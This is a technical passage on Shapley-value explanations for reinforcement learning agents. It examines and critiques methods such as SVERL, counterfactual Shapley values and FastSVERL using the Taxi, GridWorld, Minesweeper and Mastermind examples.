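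In the Taxi task, an agent drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. The state consists of the taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery and an additional −10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues examined a state in which the passenger was still waiting, and reported that $y$ contributed much more to the return than $x$. They explained that a taxi with access to $x$ but not $y$ might mistake its position for the passenger's and attempt a pick-up too early, which would lower the return, and that learning $y$ would prevent this.

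Two years later they corrected the result, because they had accidentally swapped the values of $x$ and $y$. In fact $x$ contributed more. They knew the task well and had still given a convincing explanation for the wrong numbers. The effect they described is real, but it occurs only in some coalitions, and a Shapley value averages over all of them.

It is better to check the proposed reason separately. In the 2023 results, the destination contributed negatively to the return in the same state. The proposed reason is that a taxi given the destination but not the passenger's location tends to drive to the destination too soon. One can test this by comparing the taxi's action probabilities with and without the destination in the coalition.

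### Explaining one action against another

People often want to know why an agent chose one action and not another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SVERL does not answer this directly, and propose two characteristic functions that do. Let $a^*$ be the best action, and let $Q^C$ be the action values learned by training on only the features in $C$. The *counterfactual difference* compares $a^*$ with one alternative $a$:

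$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C,a^*) - Q^C(s_C,a).$$

The *average counterfactual difference* compares it with all the actions in the set $A$:

$$v(C) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\big[Q^C(s_C,a^*) - Q^C(s_C,a)\big].$$

Both have versions that compare the values of the states the actions lead to. Those versions require knowing the next state, so Shi and colleagues recommend action values for complicated environments. No environment model is necessary, but training must be repeated for different subsets of features. The value of the empty coalition is 0 by convention, and every other subset requires its own training run, so Taxi's four features require 15 runs.

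Shi and colleagues first test their method on a small grid, GridWorld-1, where each action gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 15, and moving right is always best. In the corner square $s_1$, they compare moving right with moving up, which leaves the agent where it is. The row coordinate gets a Shapley value of 0 and the column coordinate gets 2. Averaged over the three alternatives to moving right, the values are −0.4 and 2.4. They conclude that the column matters more to the decision, which fits the intuition that moving right changes the column.

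GridWorld-1 can also be used to test what these numbers explain. As in Gridworld-A, the best action is the same everywhere, so an agent that knew neither coordinate would still move right and earn just as much. Both coordinates should therefore get 0 in a behaviour or outcome explanation, so the column's share of 2 must concern predicted returns.

The credit is questionable even as an explanation of the prediction. Staying in place wastes one action, which lowers the return by 2 in every square. Someone who knew neither coordinate would already expect moving right to be better by 2, and learning the coordinates would not change this. The coordinates receive credit only because the calculation starts from 0. Also, the values $Q^C$ come from separate training on fewer features, so they are not the original agent's predictions.

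The other experiments cover a grid with several goals, a frozen lake with holes, Taxi, Minesweeper and a pendulum whose torque has 11 possible levels. For one state on the lake, Shi and colleagues explain why the agent should move south rather than north by attributing 0.12 to the first coordinate and 0.93 to the second. The evidence is again that the contributions seem reasonable, since they do not test what the agent would do without a feature.

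The Taxi results don't fit the definition. In one state, the passenger has arrived and the best action is to drop them off. The average shares in that state are −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, which add up to about −1.5. With a baseline of 0, they should add up to the average advantage of the drop-off action, which cannot be negative if that action is the best one.

Comparing two actions doesn't require retraining. As with the two traffic phases, subtracting the behaviour shares for action $b$ from those for action $a$ explains the difference $\pi(s,a) - \pi(s,b)$ for the original agent. *BXRL* lists this difference as a quantity that a Shapley explanation could divide, but doesn't test it. In GridWorld-1, the explanation would give both coordinates 0, since the agent moves right whichever coordinates it knows. To explain how much better one action is predicted to be, one can apply conditional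 replacement to the difference between the original agent's action values, with the average difference over visited states as the baseline. This also gives both coordinates 0 when comparing moving right with staying in place.

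## Minesweeper: estimating contributions to return by running the agent

An outcome explanation requires the return the agent would earn with less information. In a small gridworld, one can calculate that return from the map. For Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues measured it by letting the agent play. They also outlined a sampling method that avoids evaluating every coalition and needs no environment model, though it requires many episodes.

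### The game and the published calculation

The board is a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden mines, which can be placed in 120 ways. On each turn the agent opens a square, and the game ends if it contains a mine. A safe square shows how many of its neighbours contain mines, and if the number is 0, the game opens the neighbours as well. The agent wins when it has opened every safe square. Its state is the visible board, represented by 16 features, each with the value 0, 1, 2 or "unopened". There are about 175,000 states and 65,536 coalitions of features.

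In the 2025 version of the game, Beechey and colleagues give a reward of −1 for opening a mine and 0 for everything else, so the expected return is minus the probability of hitting a mine. The 2023 version had a penalty of 20, which makes every outcome share 20 times as large for the same policy.

The agent was trained with Q-learning. Beechey and colleagues (2023) computed the sum over coalitions exactly, but they estimated the steady-state distribution and the expected returns by letting the agent play. Their published Shapley values therefore contain some sampling error, although they described them all as exact. Explaining one board this way requires estimating 65,536 expected returns, and explaining every board would require about 11 billion.

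### What square (4, 2) contributes

Beechey and colleagues explain two successive positions from one game. In the first, the visible numbers locate one mine and leave two possible places for the other. The agent opens square (4, 2), whose number shows which of the two places holds the mine, and then opens (4, 4). In both positions, (4, 2) gets the most credit for the agent's move and for its return. They attribute this to (4, 2) being the only square that locates the second mine, whereas many squares help to locate the first.

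This explanation fits the second position better than the first, where (4, 2) is still unopened and so shows no number. In the first position, the square probably gets credit because knowing it is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which is the best move.

In the second position, the two mined squares have negative outcome shares. Beechey and colleagues suggested that learning that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which loses the game if the square contains a mine. Their behaviour explanations showed that knowing a square was unopened did raise the probability of opening it. The same was true in the first position, yet the square with the first mine, (3, 2), did not have a negative outcome share there. This was because knowing that (3, 2) was unopened raised the probability of opening (4, 2) much more than it raised the probability of opening (3,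 2).

The link between the two kinds of explanation can be made exact, because every move opens at least one square and the agent never sees the same board twice in a game. Let $q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return after opening square $a$ and then playing normally, and let $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ be the probability of that move when the agent knows only the squares in $C$. Then

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_a \tilde\pi_s^a(C)\,q^\pi(s,a), \qquad \phi_i(\tilde v_s^\pi) = \sum_a \phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a)\,q^\pi(s,a).$$

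The second equation follows from the first by linearity. In the second position, the board determines where both mines are. If the agent makes no later mistakes, $q^\pi$ is −1 for the two mined squares and 0 for the others. A feature's outcome share is then its contribution to the probability of making a safe move, so a negative share means that knowing the square makes the agent more likely to hit a mine. The behaviour explanation also shows that the agent becomes more likely to open that same square.

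### An estimator based on pairs of episodes

In most environments a state can recur within an episode, so these equations do not hold. The method that Beechey and colleagues outlined in 2023 and 2025 also covers those cases. To estimate the outcome share of feature $i$ in state $s$:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features, as in the sampling method for SHAP, and let $C$ be the features that come before $i$.
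2. Start an episode in $s$. Whenever the agent is in $s$, draw a state $s'$ from $p^\pi(\cdot \mid s_{C\cup\{i\}})$, that is, from the states the agent visits that agree with $s$ on $C$ and $i$. Let the policy choose an action as if the agent were in $s'$, and carry it out in $s$. If the action is unavailable in $s$, draw both the state and the action again. In every other state, let the agent act normally. Call the return $G_1$.
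3. Run a second episode from $s$ in the same way, but require $s'$ to agree with $s$ only on $C$. Call the return $G_2$.
4. Record $G_1 - G_2$. Repeat $m$ times and average the results.

The published outline subtracts expected returns, and estimating each one would take several episodes. A single episode for each is enough, because the average of $G_1 - G_2$ over many repetitions is still the Shapley value.

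The agent never has to be in $s'$, which serves only as an input to the policy. If the agent draws $s'$ with probability $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ and then action $a$ with probability $\pi(s',a)$, the overall probability of $a$ is

$$\sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a) = \tilde\pi_s^a(C).$$

This is exactly the altered behaviour that the outcome game requires, and the explainer never has to calculate it.

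A new draw is needed at each visit to $s$, because a policy chooses an action each time. In square 1 of Gridworld-B, for example, an agent that knows neither coordinate should get away from the wall after seven attempts on average. If it drew a matching square only once per episode, in six episodes out of seven it would draw one where the policy goes north and walk into the wall forever. In Minesweeper, a single draw is enough because no board recurs.

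Step 2 rejects moves that are legal in $s'$ but not in $s$, such as opening a square that is already open. Suppose the matching boards give a probability of 0.5 to such a square, 0.3 to a safe unopened square and 0.2 to a mine. Rejecting the illegal move rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Beechey and colleagues prescribe this renormalisation in their 2025 definition of the outcome game. The state must be drawn again as well as the action, because a policy that always makes the same move in $s'$ would otherwise repeat the illegal move endlessly.

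Rejection also gives the agent some information about the hidden features. Even with no features known, it never tries to open a square that is already open. The outcome shares therefore leave out one benefit of seeing that a square is open, which is knowing not to choose it.

Beechey and colleagues presented the full sampler in 2025 "without investigating empirical performance or efficiency". Later that year, Beechey and Şimşek used the redrawing step to gather experience for a network that predicts returns, but they did not average pairs of episodes.

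### How many episodes it takes

A Minesweeper return is either 0 or −1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half of the games end on a mine. If the two returns in a pair are independent and each has this variance, their difference has a variance of 0.5. The standard error after $m$ pairs is $\sqrt{0.5/m}$, and a standard error of 0.01 takes

$$m = \frac{0.5}{0.01^2} = 5{,}000$$

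pairs, or 10,000 episodes. For all 16 features this comes to 160,000 episodes. An agent that rarely hits a mine needs fewer. If it does so in 5% of games, the variance of each return is 0.0475 and 950 pairs are enough. For comparison, running just ten episodes for each of the 65,536 coalitions would take about 655,000.

As with SHAP, the explainer can use one ordering to estimate every feature's contribution. It runs one episode with no squares known and another after adding each square. These 17 episodes give one difference for each feature, whereas separate pairs would take 32 episodes. With 5,000 orderings, the total is 85,000 episodes. When there are many features, Beechey and colleagues also suggest sharing credit among groups of them. If the four rows of the board were the players, each ordering would take five episodes, but the result would not give a separate contribution for square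 (4, 2).

Sharing random numbers between the two episodes in a pair can further reduce the number of pairs needed. If the returns have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference falls from 0.5 to $0.5(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number from 5,000 to 500. In Minesweeper, the two games can share the same mine layout. If the agent then makes the same first move in both and its policy is deterministic, the games are identical and the difference is 0.

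To make the first moves agree as often as possible, the explainer can first draw a board that matches on $C$. If the board also matches on $i$, both episodes use it. If not, the explainer draws another board, matching on both $C$ and $i$, for the episode in which $i$ is known. Both episodes' boards still come from the correct distributions. If the first moves differ in one pair out of ten, the variance of the difference is at most 0.1, and 1,000 pairs are enough. This method requires control of the simulator's random numbers, which nobody has in a live environment.

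Minesweeper also allows a method that needs fewer games, because the equations above reduce all the coalition values to one expected return per legal move. If five squares are unopened, playing 5,000 games for each possible first move, or 25,000 in total, is enough to keep the standard error of every feature's share at or below 0.01. The move probabilities for each coalition come from counting boards, which takes computation but no further games once the visit counts are accurate.

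All this work is for a single state, which is why Beechey and Şimşek decided against this kind of sampling. The estimates for one state do not carry over to others, and they have to be recalculated whenever the policy changes.

### Finding states that match

The sampler must draw states that agree with $s$ on the known features, in proportion to how often the agent visits them. The simplest way is to record states from ordinary play and pick at random from those that match $s$ exactly on these features. The record should exclude episodes with altered behaviour, since the agent visits states at different frequencies in them.

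Larger coalitions match fewer states in the record. Suppose the record contains 10,000 states and each additional known feature rules out half of the remaining matches. Five known features leave about 312 matches, ten leave about 10, and fourteen leave fewer than one on average, apart from copies of $s$ itself. If the only match is $s$, the agent acts as if it knew every feature. The estimator then assigns no credit to later features in the ordering and too much to earlier ones.

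With continuous features, knowing a single value usually rules out every state except $s$, so every feature gets an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out this problem. Running more episodes would not correct it, because the error is in the record of states.

Frye and colleagues used exact matching in one experiment, on survey data about drug use, and note that this was possible only because the data had few features, all binary. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes exact matching as ideal with unlimited data but inapplicable in practice. A looser rule gives each recorded case a weight that falls with its distance from the known values. A weight that falls quickly still leaves few similar cases when many features are known, but one that falls slowly ignores the dependence between features. If every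 case counts as similar, the method becomes marginal replacement.

The alternative is to train a network to generate matching cases. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns each case into a short random code and a decoder turns codes back into cases. They trained a second encoder, which receives only the known features, to produce codes like those the first encoder gives for the complete case. To generate a match, one feeds the known features to the second encoder, draws a code and decodes it.

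They compared this generator with marginal replacement and with direct regression, in which a network learns the coalition values without generating cases. The error in the table is the mean squared difference between the model's output for a complete case and the estimated value of a coalition. This error cannot reach zero, because the known features do not fully determine the output.

| Data | Marginal replacement | Generator | Direct regression | Exact matching |
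|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

On the drug data, exact matching gives the lowest achievable error. The generator removed only about half of the avoidable error of marginal replacement, while direct regression removed nearly all of it. Direct regression also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision.

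A new policy visits different states and so needs a new generator, which largely removes the advantage of reusing one generator for any model that works with the same data. Generated Minesweeper boards may also be impossible, because Frye and colleagues' decoder draws each feature separately once the code is fixed, and nothing guarantees that the numbers are consistent with two mines. The sampler would then evaluate the policy on a board that cannot occur, which is the problem conditional replacement was meant to avoid.

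Olsen and colleagues compared several kinds of estimator on simulated and real tabular data. Methods that assume a particular form for the distribution were generally the most accurate when that form was nearly correct. When the distribution was unknown, generators and regression models similar in form to the model being explained were good choices. The regression methods were often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, while the sampling methods were the reverse. Neither Olsen and colleagues nor Frye and colleagues ran tests on agents. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues suggested training Frye and colleagues' generator on an agent's stored experience, but left this to future work.

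The episode sampler only needs an action drawn with probability $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. A regression network that predicts these probabilities from the known features can supply one, so a matching state is not strictly necessary.

### Returning to the same state

Each episode must start from the state being explained. If a simulator can restore that state, 85,000 Minesweeper games take little time. Otherwise, the agent has to play until it reaches the state. If that happens in one game out of a thousand, collecting 85,000 episodes takes about 85 million games. This is practical only for states the agent visits often, such as the empty board at the start of every game.

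Restoring a saved game can also give the wrong answer, because the saved game includes the locations of the mines, while the agent's state is only the visible board. In the first of the two positions, the second mine could be in either of two places. The expected return from this state is an average over both, but reloading one saved game always puts the mine in the same place. A guess that is right in that game would look perfectly safe, although in general it would hit a mine half of the time. The explainer should therefore choose at random between the two placements before each episode. The second position does not have this problem, because the board determines where both mines are. Waiting for the agent to reach the state also avoids the problem, since each game has its own placement.

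The episodes must also be safe to run, since withholding information can make the agent lose more often. Losing is harmless in Minesweeper, but a robot or a car could crash. Running the episodes in a simulator removes the danger, but the shares then describe the simulated return, which may differ from the return in the real environment.

When running episodes is safe and takes little compute, the method can explain other quantities besides the return. *BXRL* proposes replacing the expected return with a measure of a chosen behaviour. For Minesweeper, one could record which mine ended each game. Since the return is minus the sum of the indicators "hit the first mine" and "hit the second mine", linearity splits each feature's outcome share into a part for each mine. This would directly test the explanation of the negative shares, using the same episodes.

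## Mastermind: training networks to predict Shapley values

Sampling must estimate Shapley values afresh for each state. FastSVERL, the approximate version of SVERL by Beechey and Şimşek, instead trains neural networks to output the Shapley values for any state the agent is likely to visit. Training takes a million or more updates, but each explanation then takes only one run of a network. For behaviour and prediction explanations, the method needs only the agent's outputs and a record of the states it visited.

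The main test is Mastermind, a game in which the agent tries to guess a hidden code of letters chosen by the environment. After each guess, the agent sees how many letters are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. The state is the whole board, with an empty value for guesses not yet made. Each guess gives a reward of -1, and finding the code earns a reward equal to the number of guesses allowed.

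The digits in each version's name give the code length, the number of guesses and the alphabet size. Mastermind-463 has four-letter codes, six guesses and a three-letter alphabet, so there are 81 possible codes. Each guess takes up six features (four letters and two clues), so the state has 36 features and an exact explanation would need about 69 billion coalition values.

### Learning the value of a coalition

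FastSVERL begins with a *characteristic model*, a network that estimates how the agent would act if it knew only some of the features. Each training step for behaviour explanations works as follows:

1. Draw a state $s$ from those the agent visited while following its policy.
2. Draw a coalition $C$ at random, and replace every feature outside it with a mask value that never occurs in the game.
3. Run the network on the masked state, and adjust it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the policy's action probabilities for the complete state.

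With actions drawn uniformly, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Big[\big(\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C;\beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\beta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The network cannot match every target, because different states look the same once some features are masked. For the car with road signs, masking both features makes the two junctions identical. The probability of a right turn is 1 at one and 0 at the other, and the car visits them equally often. If the network outputs $b$, its average loss is

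$$\tfrac12(1-b)^2 + \tfrac12 b^2 = \big(b-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

The best output is 0.5, the average that conditional replacement requires. The same holds for any group of states that share the known features, so a flexible enough network with perfect training would learn every coalition's value. The loss would still not be zero, and in this example it cannot fall below 0.25.

This method applies direct regression, which Frye and colleagues found more accurate than generating matching cases, to an agent's policy. The masked network never plays, unlike the Connect Four players trained with hidden colours, so the explanation still concerns the original agent. For prediction explanations, the network is trained to predict the agent's estimate of the return instead of an action probability.

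The theory allows any mask value that cannot occur in a real state. But Beechey and Şimşek found that large values made training unstable, so they used values close to those of the real features.

The models in this "model-based" framework are the networks that estimate coalition values and Shapley values, not models of the environment, as the term implies in reinforcement learning. For behaviour and predictions, the method has no environment model, and neither network learns where an action leads or what reward it earns. The transition dynamics affect the result only through the recorded states, whose frequencies approximate the steady-state distribution.

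### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

A characteristic model computes a coalition's value in a single run, but there are still $2^n$ coalitions. FastSVERL therefore trains a second network, the *Shapley model*, to output the Shapley values of all the features at once. Training it on exact Shapley values would require the very calculation the method is meant to avoid.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way around this for classifiers. They used a result that *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, which describes the Shapley values as the solution to a fitting problem. Suppose one tries to approximate a game by giving each feature a fixed number $\phi_i$ and adding up the numbers of the features in each coalition. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

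$$\mathbb{E}_{C \sim p}\Big[\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in F}\phi_i = v(F) - v(\emptyset),$$

provided that one draws the coalitions, excluding the empty and the full one, with probabilities

$$p(C) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

These weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With eight features, about 44% of draws have exactly one feature known or one unknown. A particular coalition of one feature is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as a particular coalition of four.

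To see why the solution is the Shapley value, take the derivative of the weighted error with respect to $\phi_i$. At the constrained minimum,

$$\sum_{C \ni i} p(C)\Big[v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{k \in C}\phi_k\Big]$$

has the same value for every feature $i$. Now subtract the expression for feature $j$ from the one for feature $i$. Coalitions that contain both features cancel. Those that remain form pairs, $S \cup \{i\}$ and $S \cup \{j\}$, where $S$ contains neither feature. Both members of a pair have the same size and so the same weight, which is proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{|S|}$. Solving for the difference between the two numbers gives

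$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}}.$$

Subtracting the ordinary Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression, so the fitted numbers differ from one another by the same amounts as the Shapley values do. The constraint also gives them the same total, so they must be the Shapley values.

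A network can learn to predict Shapley values from random coalitions, without examples of correct values. Each training step draws a state, an action and a coalition, adds up the network's outputs for the features in the coalition, and compares the sum with $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this approach shifts computation to the developer, who trains the network once so that later users get quick explanations.

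### Restoring the correct total

Nothing forces a network's outputs to add up to the correct total. FastSVERL corrects them after training by dividing any shortfall or excess equally among the features:

$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(F) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in F}\hat\phi_j\Big).$$

It may seem surprising that such a crude correction gives exact values. Two features are enough to show why it works. The only coalitions in the fit are then $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, and a perfectly trained network without the constraint outputs $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)$. These are the contributions of each feature when it comes first. Adding half of the missing total to the first one gives

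$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

which is the average of what feature 1 contributes when it comes first and when it comes second, and so is its Shapley value. At the car's first junction, the uncorrected outputs for a right turn are 0.5 for direction and 0.5 for distance. They add up to 1, but the total to share is only 0.5. Taking 0.25 from each gives the correct 0.25.

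The argument extends to any number of features. Without the constraint, the derivative expression above is zero for every feature, so it is still the same for all of them, and the differences between the outputs are already correct. Only their common level can be wrong, and an equal correction fixes that. (The proof in the FastSVERL paper says that the correction preserves the minimiser of the unconstrained loss. The car shows that it does not, since it changes the outputs from 0.5 to 0.25, but the paper's conclusion is right.)

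The correction also helps when training is imperfect. Jethani and colleagues prove that it never moves the outputs further from the true Shapley values, as long as the total is correct. For behaviour explanations the total is easy to get right, because $v(F)$ is the policy's own output and $v(\emptyset)$ is an average over the recorded states. Applying the correction during training as well helps more. On census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without correction, 0.041 with correction only after training and 0.023 with correction both during and after training. FastSVERL applies it only after training, so applying it during training too may be an easy improvement.

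The final loss depends on how strongly the features interact as well as on how well the network has learned. In the parliament with seats of 49, 49 and 2, an unconstrained network would give each party 0.4, which the correction would reduce to the exact 1/3. But at 0.4 the average loss is 0.1, because no three fixed numbers can make each party alone worth 0 and every pair worth 1. With three or more features, a perfect Shapley model has zero loss only if the features' contributions simply add up.

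### Using one matching state in place of a network

Training two networks takes more computation, and the second inherits the errors of the first. Beechey and Şimşek also propose a version without a characteristic model. Whenever the Shapley model's loss requires a coalition's value, this version draws one recorded state $s'$ that agrees with $s$ on the known features and uses $\pi(s',a)$ instead.

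A single state is a very poor estimate of an average. In square 1 of Gridworld-B, for example, an agent that knows only $y$ goes east with probability 1/3, but a single matching state always gives 0 or 1. Let $b$ be the value the Shapley model implies for this coalition, that is, $v(\emptyset)$ plus its output for $y$. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac13(1-b)^2 + \tfrac23 b^2 = \big(b-\tfrac13\big)^2 + \tfrac29.$$

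The first term is the loss that the exact coalition value would give. The second is the variance of the single draw, which the network's parameters cannot change. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(\pi(s',a)-b)^2\big] = \big(\tilde\pi_s^a(C)-b\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\pi(s',a)\mid s_C\big).$$

The noise raises the loss by a constant, so the best parameters stay the same. The paper's proof leaves out the variance term and treats the two losses as equal, but this does not affect the result. The noise makes individual updates less reliable, so training may take longer.

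In Mastermind-222, the single-sample version converged before the two-network version had finished training its characteristic model, which roughly halved the total training time. It was as accurate as a Shapley model trained on exact coalition values and converged slightly faster. Beechey and Şimşek suggest that the noise keeps the network from fitting each batch of data too closely. The single-sample version also converged faster than the two-network version in Mastermind-333 and a small gridworld.

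In the larger games, training the characteristic model takes about 60% of all updates for behaviour explanations, so leaving it out could save even more there. But the single-sample version needs recorded states that match exactly, and so has the same problem as the Minesweeper sampler when many features are known. The published tests of this version only go up to Mastermind-333, which has 15 features.

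### Accuracy where exact values exist

Beechey and Şimşek measured the networks' accuracy by comparing their outputs with exact calculations. Mastermind-222 has eight features and four possible guesses. Of its 53 states, 44 are finished games, so the agent makes a decision in nine. Mastermind-333 has 15 features, 27 possible guesses and over 100,000 states, which is about the largest size at which behaviour and prediction explanations can be calculated exactly. Over 20 training runs, the networks in both games converged to a low error with little variation between runs. The mean squared error of the behaviour characteristic model in Mastermind-222 fell below 0.01.

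A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. That is tolerable for a coalition's value, which is a probability between 0 and 1, but Shapley values are usually much smaller. Suppose an agent in Mastermind-222 is always certain of its guess and makes each of the four guesses equally often. The features' Shapley values then sum to 0.75 for the guess it makes and −0.25 for each of the others. Divided equally among eight features, that is about 0.09 and −0.03 per feature. A typical error of 0.1 would be larger than these values, and a network that output 0 for everything would have a mean squared error of only 0.003. Real Shapley values are less equal, which makes them easier to distinguish from 0. Still, a mean squared error below 0.01 is weak evidence that a network has ranked the features correctly.

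Errors in the characteristic model also affect the Shapley model, since the second network learns to explain the first network's estimates. In the experiments, Shapley models trained on approximate coalition values were less accurate than those trained on exact ones. Because Shapley values are linear, the error passed on to a feature's share is itself a Shapley value, calculated from the errors in the coalition values. Its size depends on the pattern of those errors. If they are independent from one coalition to the next and typically 0.1 in size, they largely cancel, and with eight features the resulting error in a share is about 0.03. But if the characteristic model has not learned to use a feature, its outputs are the same whether or not that feature is known. The feature's share is then 0, apart from the correction of the total, however much the agent relies on it. Such a mistake may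 barely raise the average error if the feature matters in only a few states.

Farhadyar and colleagues found a modest rank correlation between exact Shapley values and those from a similar network, which is a further reason for caution. The correlation is high enough to pick out some important features, but not to trust the whole ranking.

### How the cost grows

Beechey and Şimşek counted the training updates needed to reach an error of 0.01 in Hypercube, a gridworld with $n$ dimensions and sides of length $l$. Each state consists of $n$ coordinates, so there are $n$ features and $l^n$ states. With the number of features fixed, the number of updates grew roughly as a power of the number of states. With the number of states fixed, adding features made little difference. They conclude that the amount of training needed depends on the number of states rather than the number of features.

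In most environments, however, a new feature adds states. Going from three dimensions of length 4 to six increases the number of states from 64 to 4,096. Keeping the number of states fixed while adding dimensions requires shorter sides. For example, a grid with 64 states can have two dimensions of length 8, three of length 4 or six of length 2.

The fixed threshold may also make the Shapley model's task look easier when there are more features. If ten features share a total of 1 equally, a network that always outputs 0 already has a mean squared error of 0.01. With five features its error is 0.04, which must still fall to reach the threshold.

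The larger Mastermind games are far beyond exact calculation. Training stopped when the loss no longer improved, and Beechey and Şimşek averaged the results over ten runs:

| Game | Features | States (at least) | Behaviour: characteristic model | Behaviour: Shapley model | Prediction: characteristic model | Prediction: Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
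| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The last four columns give the number of updates in millions. Allowing for variation between runs, behaviour explanations took no more updates for the largest game than for the smallest, although the largest has about 6,500 times as many states and 4,096 times as many coalitions.

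This result is useful, but it shows only that the networks stopped improving, which can also happen when their values are wrong. The final losses do not show whether the values are accurate either, because even perfect networks would have losses above zero, by an unknown amount. For behaviour, the characteristic model's loss was between 0.0036 and 0.0038. With 81 possible guesses, a network that ignored the board and always output the agent's overall frequency for each guess would have a loss of at most 0.012. If the agent spreads its guesses widely, the characteristic model has therefore learned something about the board, but it is unclear how much of its remaining loss is error. The Shapley model's loss, between 0.0010 and 0.0019, measures its fit to the characteristic model's estimates, not to the true values.

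The problem is also easier than the number of states suggests. An agent that always makes the guess with the highest estimated return plays the same game every time it faces the same code. With 81 codes and at most six guesses per game, it makes decisions from the empty board and at most 405 other positions. All other states have a frequency of zero under its policy, so they don't affect the coalition values. This may be why, unlike in Hypercube, the computation required did not grow with the number of states.

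Accuracy in the large games may also be easier to check than Beechey and Şimşek suggest. They say it cannot be validated there, which is true if validation requires an exact calculation over all coalitions. But if the agent visits only a few hundred positions, one can find any coalition's exact value by averaging over the positions that match on its features, and then estimate the Shapley values by sampling orderings. As with SHAP, 10,000 orderings give a standard error of at most 0.01 for each share. For one position in Mastermind-463, this takes about 150 million comparisons between positions, a small job for an ordinary computer. Repeating the calculation for a few dozen positions would show how accurate the networks are.

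### Reading one explanation

In place of an accuracy test, Beechey and Şimşek show the behaviour explanation for one position in Mastermind-463. The agent has made four guesses:

| Guess | Letters | Right place | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A C A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | C C C C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C B C C | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B C C C | 2 | 2 |

The agent's next guess is C C C B. The features with the largest shares belong to guesses 2 to 4, while the first guess and the two unused rows have a neutral influence. Beechey and Şimşek warn against reading too much into one example but find the explanation logical, because guesses 2 to 4 show that the code has one B and three Cs, which makes the first guess redundant.

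The first guess, however, is needed to identify the code. Guesses 3 and 4 rule out a B in the first or second place, which leaves C C B C and C C C B. Only the first guess, A A C A, separates these. Its clue shows that the C is in the right place, so the code must be C C C B.

The neutral shares could still be partly correct. If the agent always opens with A A C A, those four letters carry no information and should get 0. The neutral shares of the two clues are harder to explain. The agent chose its later guesses after seeing the first clues, so those guesses may reveal what the clues were, but this redundancy would not explain a share of zero. Under conditional replacement, features with overlapping information normally share the credit, as the arrow and the distance do on the road signs. As with the swapped taxi coordinates, an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the numbers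 are right. Sampling orderings for this position would show whether they are.

The unused rows are a better test of the networks. The sixth row is always empty when the agent makes a decision, because the sixth guess ends the game. Knowing a feature that never varies cannot change any coalition's value, so its exact share is 0 for every policy. The near-zero shares show that the approximation handles this case correctly, but they are not evidence about the agent's strategy.

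### Missing comparisons

Beechey and Şimşek describe their experiments as illustrations and did not compare FastSVERL with any other estimator. They set sampling aside because it has to start again for each state. That is a good reason when someone wants thousands of explanations, but a person investigating one strange decision needs only one. The improved sampling methods described earlier, such as regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, would be natural comparisons. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) still lists regression-adjusted Monte Carlo among the usual ways of approximating Shapley values.

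Jethani and colleagues compared trained networks with sampling methods for explaining classifiers. On tables of news, census and bankruptcy data, the sampling methods needed between 200 and 2,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of a single run of the trained network. On small images from CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes, after which explaining 1,000 images took about two seconds. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain the same images, so training saves time only after about 1,500 explanations. On larger images, where KernelSHAP is slower and training was quicker, training saves time after about 135. The same calculation can't be made for FastSVERL because Beechey and Şimşek reported numbers of updates but did not record how long the experiments took.

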